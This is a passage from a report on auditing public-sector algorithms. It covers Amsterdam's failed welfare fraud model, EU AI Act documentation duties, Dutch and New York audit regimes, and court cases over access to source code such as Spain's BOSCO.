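To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labeled investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled investigation-worthy. If each investigation-worthy non-Western applicant gets a weight of 0.83 and each other non-Western applicant a weight of 1.25, the two groups each have a total weight of about 50. Swapping the two weights gives the same balance among Western applicants. An input that only tracks nationality then no longer helps predict the label, so the trained model is less likely to raise scores because of it.

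After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between these two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, had also grown.

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a live pilot in mid-2023, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), produced with MIT Technology Review. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at identifying the cases that warranted investigation.

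Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.3 to 7 points. If both percentages were twice as high, the interval would be about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

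It is also unclear whether the model was more or less biased than caseworkers during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications. Either way, the model passed its bias test on past applications but failed on live ones. Hilde Weerts, interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, goes further, saying that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

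In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city said it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The city still claims there that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot results contradict at least part of that claim.

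### What the audit could not decide

Nobody in Amsterdam seriously disputes that the pilot failed. People still disagree about whether the city was right to try.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was proud of the process. The city had consulted experts, tested for bias and published what it was doing. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI who was not involved, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

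More than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had asked the city to stop the project. The council's criticism had already led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm.

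An auditor can check the 3 percent figure, which would mean about 48 fraudulent applications in a pilot of 1,600. An auditor can also count the investigations that find nothing, which are more than half of the total according to the city's own figures. Neither number determines how many needless investigations are acceptable for each fraud prevented, or whether the city should use a model to profile people who need welfare.

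Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, raised two objections. He warned that reweighting by nationality could disadvantage migrant women even if it didn't disadvantage migrants as a whole. The counts that the city returned covered one characteristic at a time, so they don't show whether this happened, but the journalists could have tested it by sending one more script. De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that even a perfect bias test would not have answered. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it.

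Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) is a letter from the city executive to the city's audit office, written after the pilot and before the decision to stop. The executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary, but agreed to approve high-risk ones itself and to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out bias and what trade-offs that involved. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, had complained that the city merely informed the council about Smart Check after years of work. In her view, what counts as bias and when profiling is justified are political and ethical questions that no checklist can answer.

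After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, finds this hard to accept. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

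## Documentation and audit reports, and how complete they are in practice

Amsterdam's own officials could not fully reproduce their work on the fraud model. An outside expert who arrives later has even less information and depends on records made at the time. Researchers have designed standard formats for such records, and lawmakers in the European Union and New York City have made some of these records compulsory. Counts so far suggest that many organisations do not keep or publish them.

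### What each kind of record preserves

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the model card, a counterpart for trained models. The table applies these and four other kinds of record to the hypothetical city's fraud model.

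| Record | What it contains | What an expert can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How people selected, labelled and cleaned a dataset | Whose past investigations supplied the examples, and what counted as fraud |
| Model card | A model's version, intended use and test results, ideally for each group | The error rates claimed for that version, and the cases behind them |
| Decision log | The time, model version, inputs, score and later actions in each case | How one household came to score 0.31 in March |
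| Impact assessment | The purpose, the people affected, the expected harms and the safeguards | Which harms the city foresaw, and what it promised to do about them |
| Public algorithm register | A short public entry for each system that an authority uses | That the model exists, what it is for and who answers for it |
| Audit card | The auditor's identity, scope, methods, access and independence | Which claims the auditor could test |

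The records are most useful together. Suppose a household asks why the city withheld its rent money in March. The decision log gives the score of 0.31, the 30 inputs and the version number. If the city archived that version, an auditor can run the inputs again and check whether they produce the same score. The model card for that version gives its false positive rate, and the datasheet might show that the training data counted honest mistakes as fraud. Without the version number, the auditor can't tell which model to run or which card applies.

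Logs tend to record what software does better than what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mainly record events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, two officials may each believe the other has checked a score, and a log of the model's outputs would still look normal.

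Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025, after finding that most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important facts about how the evaluation was done. A card for the Rotterdam audit would note that the journalists had no data on fraud outcomes, and a card for the Amsterdam audit would note that city officials ran the tests. Readers could then see why only the Amsterdam audit reported false positives.

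Developers' documentation often omits the information that auditors most need. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cards usually described the training, but many had nothing on evaluation or limitations. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

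Even a full set of datasheets and model cards covers mainly the technical work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader review, in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and compare the answers and the documents with a list of good practices. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and found problems particular to each system. Because they were applying their own method, the trial does not show whether other reviewers would find the same problems.

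### The technical file under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will make many of these records compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and public benefits, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The city's fraud model would probably fall under Annex III because it affects whether people receive a benefit.

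Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to prepare a technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, which are relevant to several of the questions an auditor would ask.

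| The auditor's question | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| Which system is this? | The version, its relation to earlier versions, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime |
| How does it decide? | The general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters |
| What did it learn from? | The origin and selection of the training data, and how people labelled and cleaned them |
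| How accurate is it? | Expected accuracy overall and for specific groups, measures of potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports |
| What should staff do? | The human oversight that the system needs, and the technical help that staff need to interpret its outputs |

Some of these items would have saved earlier auditors much work. A statement of what the system optimises for would have shown that the American hospital score predicted cost, and a description of the labelling would have shown what Rotterdam counted as fraud. But the list does not include the trained weights, so the file would not necessarily let anyone recalculate a COMPAS score. The file also describes the oversight that the provider considers necessary, which may differ from what caseworkers do in practice.

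The rules on logs are looser. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use. The law specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The law has no equivalent list for welfare scores, so a provider could design a log that omits the caseworker's name and still argue that it complies.

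Logs may also be deleted long before the technical file is. *Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, while the law firm Taylor Wessing puts the minimum for logs at six months. If a household challenges a March decision in October, the city might still have a thorough description of the model but no record of what the model did in that household's case.

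For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. Notified bodies, independent organisations that governments appoint to assess products, currently assess only biometric systems within Annex III, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, makes clear. Verma and colleagues overstate this role when they describe notified bodies as auditing high-risk systems from policing to education before deployment. A welfare agency that builds its own fraud model can write the file, judge it sufficient and start using the model without any outside expert having read the file.

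### Who may read the file, and from when

The main outside readers will be market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if they make a reasoned request, show that they need the code to assess compliance, and have already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 74* adds that they can exercise their powers remotely. These provisions mention source code but not trained weights, which matter more in a model that learned its rule from data.

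Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents through the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendments require that authority to respond without undue delay and, where necessary, to obtain the documents from the provider or the organisation using the system. If the documents don't settle whether a violation occurred, the rights body can ask for technical testing, according to *Article 77, EU AI Act*. The rights body must keep what it receives confidential. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it.

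These provisions do not give journalists, academics or the people being scored a right to see the file, though an affected person may have a separate right to an explanation. A newsroom investigating a city's fraud model would still need a freedom-of-information request, the city's cooperation or an accidental disclosure.

Nor do the duties apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. As of December 2026, the timetable is:

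| High-risk system | Documentation and logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New system with a use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| New system covered through product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | The relevant start date above, but only if its design changes significantly from then on |

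"Older" systems are those already on the market or in service before the start date for their category. A city that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, if it doesn't significantly change the design after the start date. That would leave nearly three years in which the model could cut people's rent money without having to meet the requirements.

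The European Union attributes the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Nobody can yet measure how complete the files are, so the best evidence of what to expect comes from older audits and laws.

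### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

A state auditor can examine records that a journalist would have to request. In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and policy, developed a framework of basic requirements for algorithms in consultation with government organisations. The government had no such requirements of its own. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

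The Court then chose nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. All had to be in use. The Court looked for algorithms with large effects on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and it wanted a mixture of policy areas and types of algorithm. Some were simple, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions about housing benefit, pandemic support for businesses, or medical fitness to drive. The auditors assessed each algorithm against the framework, using their earlier analysis and new information.

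The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Algorithms at the police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data failed several of them. The police used their algorithm to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but did not check it for bias. The other two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The benefits department, the enterprise agency and the Social Insurance Bank did not have their general IT controls in order.

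The identity office used an algorithm to assess the quality of passport photographs but could not independently verify that the algorithm did this correctly. It could have given an outside auditor, at best, the supplier's assurance at second hand. Six of the nine organisations also did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An organisation's records are a poor basis for checking anything else if it doesn't know who can alter its data.

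The Court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so its result of three in nine is not an estimate for the whole Dutch government. Passing was also a modest achievement, because the framework tested whether an organisation had its algorithm under control, and an organisation can do that while using a rule that many citizens would consider unjust. The Court also saw risks in abandoning algorithms. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

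The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to inform parliament of further measures. An inventory that the Court published in October 2024 showed a wider problem. In it, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5 percent of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. Experts can use the register to confirm that a system exists, but at that time they could conclude almost nothing from a missing entry.

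### New York's published bias audits

New York City went further than the Dutch register by requiring employers to publish a summary of the yearly bias audit of their hiring tools. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also requires employers to notify candidates.

The central figure in each summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 12 percent of men and 10 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.83. American employment lawyers often use the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for a ratio of 0.83 runs from about 0.65 to 1.07, so the true ratio could be well below 0.8.

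To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required information from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since they might not use such a tool or might have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters always weigh the score against other things can decide that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't see how it reached that decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing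 report whether the employer is complying with the law or violating it.

The same discretion makes the published reports hard to interpret. Nearly all of them listed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply to them. An expert who averaged the published ratios would therefore learn little about hiring in New York beyond the employers willing to publish.

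In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

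The gap between one case and 17 is more informative than the low number of published reports, because both teams examined the same companies. It suggests that the city missed violations that a more careful review could find. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and some of the employers may have had a valid exemption.

### What auditors say they are missing

Researchers can't learn from published reports why an audit omitted something or never took place, so they have asked auditors. The best-known study of the field is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working on or near algorithm audits, received survey answers from 152 people and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Only 1 percent of survey respondents considered existing regulation sufficient.

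The scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues reports that auditors working without a company's consent could publish freely but struggled to get access to data and systems, while auditors hired by the company had more access but often could not disclose their findings. The researchers recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, and disclosure of the main findings so that other experts could review them.

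A legal duty to audit does not guarantee that auditors can get the data they need. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York's law. Auditors had great difficulty obtaining data from employers and the vendors that build the tools. They also disagreed about what made an auditor legitimate, since some mainly calculated the required ratios while others advised clients more broadly. Interviewees said that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt, which fits how few reports Wright's students found.

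Missing data can reverse the result of an audit even when every calculation is correct. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and 300 of each do not state their sex. Among the applicants who do, the tool selects 70 of 700 women and 84 of 700 men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.83. Among those who do not, it selects 15 of the women and 45 of the men. For all applicants together, the selection rates are 8.5 percent for women and 12.9 percent for men, and the ratio is 0.66. The auditor can report that 600 people are missing from the calculation, but can't calculate the lower ratio.

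Better software solves only some of the problems auditors face. Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and examined 390 audit tools to find out what auditors lack. They found many tools for evaluating systems and setting standards, but far fewer for discovering harms or getting someone to act on the findings. Even with excellent fairness software, an auditor who has no applicant data can't measure how fairly a system treats applicants.

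*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together with other components, systems and surroundings. The 58 were selected from 4,259 documents, most of them found through database searches in November 2024. Nearly 75 percent took an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues attribute partly to limited access to datasets, model parameters and ways of correcting faults. Developers took part in 46.6 percent of the audits. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

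The 75 percent figure does not measure the share of all AI audits that companies carry out themselves, because the review covers one specialised type of audit and 65.5 percent of its documents propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one. The figure may also be little more than the remainder after Davis and colleagues counted the 25.9 percent of documents that involve outside vendors. It is better evidence of what researchers expect auditors to be able to see. Researchers apparently find it easier to design audits for people who already have access.

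Surveys and interviews can reliably identify obstacles, because an auditor knows whether a vendor refused to provide data. They are much weaker evidence of how common those obstacles are. Nobody has a complete list of auditors to sample from at random, and people with frustrating experiences may be more likely to respond. Auditors also benefit professionally from stricter audit laws and wider access. They can't report faults they missed, so a survey can't establish how often audits fail. The evidence on access is more convincing than any single survey, because auditors in New York, academics reviewing the literature and journalists in the Netherlands all describe much the same problem.

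### Can paperwork replace scrutiny?

Critics of compulsory documentation worry that organisations will point to their documents instead of fixing problems. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It cites an outside privacy assessment that Google submitted to American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against some of Google's services in the same period. It measured Google against the company's own goals, so it could be favourable even if the company's privacy practices were unsound.

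A critical report can also fail, because the company may not have to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that called its approach too reactive and piecemeal. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and was not obliged to adopt any. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent but asks what failing an audit means if the company doesn't have to change anything.

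The sociologist Michael Power made a deeper version of this criticism in the 1990s. Verma and colleagues recount that he described auditing as an active process of making things auditable. Organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. If a city must document human review, it may add a compulsory tick-box, and caseworkers will tick it. The file improves, but the review stays the same or gets worse because caseworkers now have less time to read. This criticism applies to the AI Act wherever providers judge their own files, and to New York's law as long as employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

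The usual reply is that later checks are impossible without records. Rotterdam's unexplained code for native language supports this, because even full access to the model could not reveal what the code meant. Similarly, if nobody records which version of a model scored a household, even a court order can't recover that information years later.

Records also commit an organisation to claims that others can disprove. A signed test report with a stated error rate is much easier to challenge than a spokesperson's assurance of accuracy. Under the amended AI Act, an organisation that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information can be fined. Even the doubtful claim in Amsterdam's register entry is useful, because anyone can compare it with the results of the pilot.

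The reply is convincing only if somebody makes such comparisons. New York's experience suggests that requiring publication achieves little when the enforcer rarely checks for compliance. The comparison need not be expensive. Suppose the city's review log falsely records a caseworker's approval in one case out of 20, and that interviews or payment records would expose each false entry. An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen cases from the log has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

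## Court cases over access to source code and decision logic

An auditor who has an agency's records can check a sample within days, but if the agency withholds them, outsiders may have to sue for access. Judges then decide whether the reasons for secrecy outweigh the need for outside checks. One of the longest such disputes concerned BOSCO, a Spanish program that determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill.

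### How BOSCO decides

BOSCO is rule-based software, which means that programmers wrote its decision rule instead of deriving it from data. It applies a regulation that lists who counts as a "vulnerable consumer" and therefore qualifies for the discount. The Spanish government put it into service in November 2017. A decision takes four steps:

1. A customer applies to an electricity company.
2. The company enters the details of the customer and the rest of the household.
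3. BOSCO checks them against official records, such as tax data, and applies the conditions in the regulation.
4. The company sees whether the customer qualifies and has to follow that result.

If BOSCO can't complete the check, it gives the reason. If it finds that the customer does not qualify, it gives none.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions, had its own calculator for the discount. Two programs that apply the same regulation to the same household should give the same result. If they don't, at least one is wrong, and reading the regulation can usually show which. By comparing results, Civio found that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* dates this discovery to 2019. In court, Civio gave two examples: BOSCO turned down widows, and it demanded from large families a form of consent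 that the law did not require.

This kind of comparison doesn't require access to the code, but it finds errors only in the types of household that somebody thinks to test. Civio wanted to read the code to check for other errors.

### The government's case for secrecy

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the Ministry for the Ecological Transition for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio then received a functional analysis describing what the program does and a set of test cases describing how it should respond to different types of applicant.

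The government first argued that the program was the state's intellectual property and that anyone who obtained the code could copy it. Its second argument was security. A senior IT official warned that an attacker could search the code for a flaw nobody else knew about and use it to reach tax and social security records, or to find out which applicants were disabled or had suffered gender-based violence. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the official's report also raised the possibility that attackers could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, added that disclosing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious.

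Two courts accepted these arguments, in December 2021 and April 2024. The first also held that Civio could manage without the code, because the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and anyone wrongly refused could challenge the decision. Neither point is convincing. A functional analysis describes the program its designers intended, and the code may do something else. A customer who gets no reasons also has little to base a challenge on. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a legal commentary from August 2026, adds that these customers would have to use consumer law instead of the administrative courts, because a private company ultimately applies or withholds the discount.

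### How the Supreme Court answered

Spain's Supreme Court overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025, nearly seven years after Civio's request. Its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), requires the state to give Civio the source code. By then the transparency council had changed its position on algorithms and withdrawn from the case.

The court agreed that copyright protects the code, which Civio had conceded at the hearing. But Spain's transparency law requires judges to weigh copyright against the public interest, so copyright does not automatically block access. The court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. Those aims matter much less when the state writes a program to carry out a public duty and is not competing in a market. The state could reduce any remaining risk by attaching conditions, such as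 a ban on passing the code on or a signed promise to use it for a limited purpose.

The court could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure carried security risks, but it could decide how much weight to give them. The National Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so if it were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public system. The court also noted that the code contained no applicants' data, that agencies can foresee most such risks when they design a program, and that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early. It cited Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app, whose code is public. These are good reasons to reject a blanket refusal, but weaker evidence that releasing BOSCO's code would be safe, since the court described both the risks and the security benefits of scrutiny as only potential.

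Several facts about BOSCO favoured access. It decides automatically whether poorer households get help, and it gives no reasons when it refuses. One mistake in the code affects everyone in the same situation, unlike a clerk's occasional slip. No independent authority supervised such programs. The court concluded that a functional explanation was not enough, because without the code nobody could check in detail whether BOSCO's instructions followed the law.

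Civio wrote that the ruling now covers any program public bodies use that affects citizens. The court was more cautious, writing that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code. An agency that buys a commercial score could argue that a supplier's intellectual property deserves more protection than the state's. The point about missing supervisors will also be weaker for trained systems once regulators start enforcing the EU's AI Act.

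### Waiting for the code

At the end of 2025, Civio still did not have the source code. Its public collection of case documents includes the functional analysis and the test cases but not the code, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Handing over the code could lead to another dispute. The court mentioned confidentiality conditions only as examples and did not order any, so the ministry might try to impose some, and Civio might want to publish what it finds.

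Public bodies in Spain often fail to comply after losing a transparency dispute. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that public bodies had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025. Of these, 324 concerned the central government.

Civio has taken a similar case to the high court of Galicia, in north-western Spain, over an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), the regional government and its transparency commission still refuse to share the model. They argue that publication would cost them their "return on investment", and they also cite unspecified security problems. The investment argument is more interesting, because the Supreme Court gave BOSCO's copyright little weight partly on the ground that the program was not a market product.

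### What source code would show about a trained model

An auditor with BOSCO's code can compare it with the regulation condition by condition. Suppose a regulation entitles everyone on a minimum pension to a discount, and the program contains the rule "accept if the pension is for retirement or disability". The auditor can see that the rule omits widows' pensions and that the mistake affects every widow who doesn't qualify on other grounds.

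A model trained on past decisions would contain no such rule. It might refuse many widows because of the combined effect of its weights on age, income and household size, and those weights are not in the source code.

| What the auditor wants to know | Source code of a rule-based program | Source code of a trained model, without its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which records does it use? | Shown | Shown, if the code for preparing the data is included |
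| How does it treat missing information? | Shown | Usually shown |
| What is it trying to predict? | Does not apply | Usually shown in the training code |
| Why did it refuse this person? | Can be worked out from the person's data | Not shown |
| Does it refuse anyone who is entitled? | Can often be worked out by reading the rules | Not shown |
| Are the records about people correct? | Not shown | Not shown |
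| Is this the version in use? | Not shown | Not shown |

A court order that covered only the source code would not give an auditor enough to test a trained model. The order would also have to cover the model's weights, the definitions of its inputs and its version number. With these, the auditor could at least run the model on invented applicants, even if it was too complex to understand by reading it.

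The last two rows also apply to BOSCO. Civio would still need evidence that the tax records are right and that the electricity companies use the version it receives.

### Secret scores in two American cases

American judges have dealt with secrecy mostly as a question of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes someone's liberty or property. In 2013, a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge referred at sentencing to COMPAS scores that rated Loomis as high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer treated the calculation as a trade secret.

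In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record used to calculate his risk scores, and it accepted the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But it barred judges from relying on such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports judges receive to warn them that the calculation is secret and that studies have raised concerns about racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

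Checking the inputs can reveal false information, but not whether each input was given the right weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had turned down the developer's request to file a brief.

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS, to estimate each teacher's effect on students' test results, and wanted to use the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' union sued in 2014, and in May 2017 a federal judge ruled that its claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. A data entry mistake or an error in the code could produce a wrong score, and a teacher had no way to find out. The district also would not correct a single score, because it would have had to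 pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The judge objected to the scores' secrecy, whether or not EVAAS was accurate, but did not think SAS should have to reveal its trade secret. A public employer that can't use a secret score fairly should instead stop using it for that purpose. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while teachers had no way to verify them.

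Differences between the cases help reconcile the two outcomes. The Wisconsin court treated the score as one consideration among several, whereas in Houston a teacher could lose their job over a low score. The Houston ruling also only allowed a claim to proceed, and the case settled before any court made a final decision on whether the district had violated the teachers' rights. Neither ruling required a developer to disclose its formula, so neither helped outside experts check one.

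### The European right to an explanation

European data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, but CK could not get the authorities in Vienna to enforce that decision.

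The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a form CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different personal data would have changed the result, may be enough.

A company may object that even this would reveal a trade secret. The court set out a procedure for such cases:

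1. The company gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court.
2. The authority or court weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.
3. It decides how much the person may see.

National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

This procedure could make explanations more reliable, because an authority that has the formula can catch mistakes in the explanation a company writes. But the judgment does not require the authority to appoint a technical expert, and one person's explanation doesn't show a system's error rates. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, but the hypothetical city with the fraud model could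 argue that its caseworkers make the decision.

Civio's right to source code and CK's right to an explanation complement each other. The source code would let Civio check the rule for everyone without seeing anybody's data, while CK is entitled to learn how a rule worked in one case, though not necessarily to see the rule itself. A customer whom BOSCO refuses may also be able to claim an explanation, because Spain's data protection agency decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated individual decisions. The Tribunal Supremo noted that the right to an explanation neither grants nor rules out access to source code.

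### Automated checks on South African grants

Access to code would have helped much less in a South African case. During the pandemic, the government introduced a small monthly grant for adults with little or no income. It automatically checks applicants against official databases and their bank accounts. When the case came to court, the grant was 370 rand a month, and more than 624 rand coming into an account in a month could disqualify the applicant, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative who had no account.

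The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations behind these checks. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. It found fault with the online-only application process, the use of databases and bank accounts to exclude people, and an appeal process that did not let applicants submit new evidence. The government then applied for leave to appeal, which normally suspends a ruling, so the judgment did not immediately change how the government checked applicants.

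The dispute was over whether the government should treat a deposit as income. The challengers could see the problem in the published rules and in what happened to applicants. An expert who read the source code might have confirmed that the software compared deposits with the threshold as intended.

### Who gained access

| Case | What the challengers could see | Confidentiality terms | How long it took |
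|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | Civio got the functional analysis and test cases, and a right to the source code | None in the order; the court suggested some | Request in 2018, documents in 2019, right to the code in 2025, no code by the end of that year |
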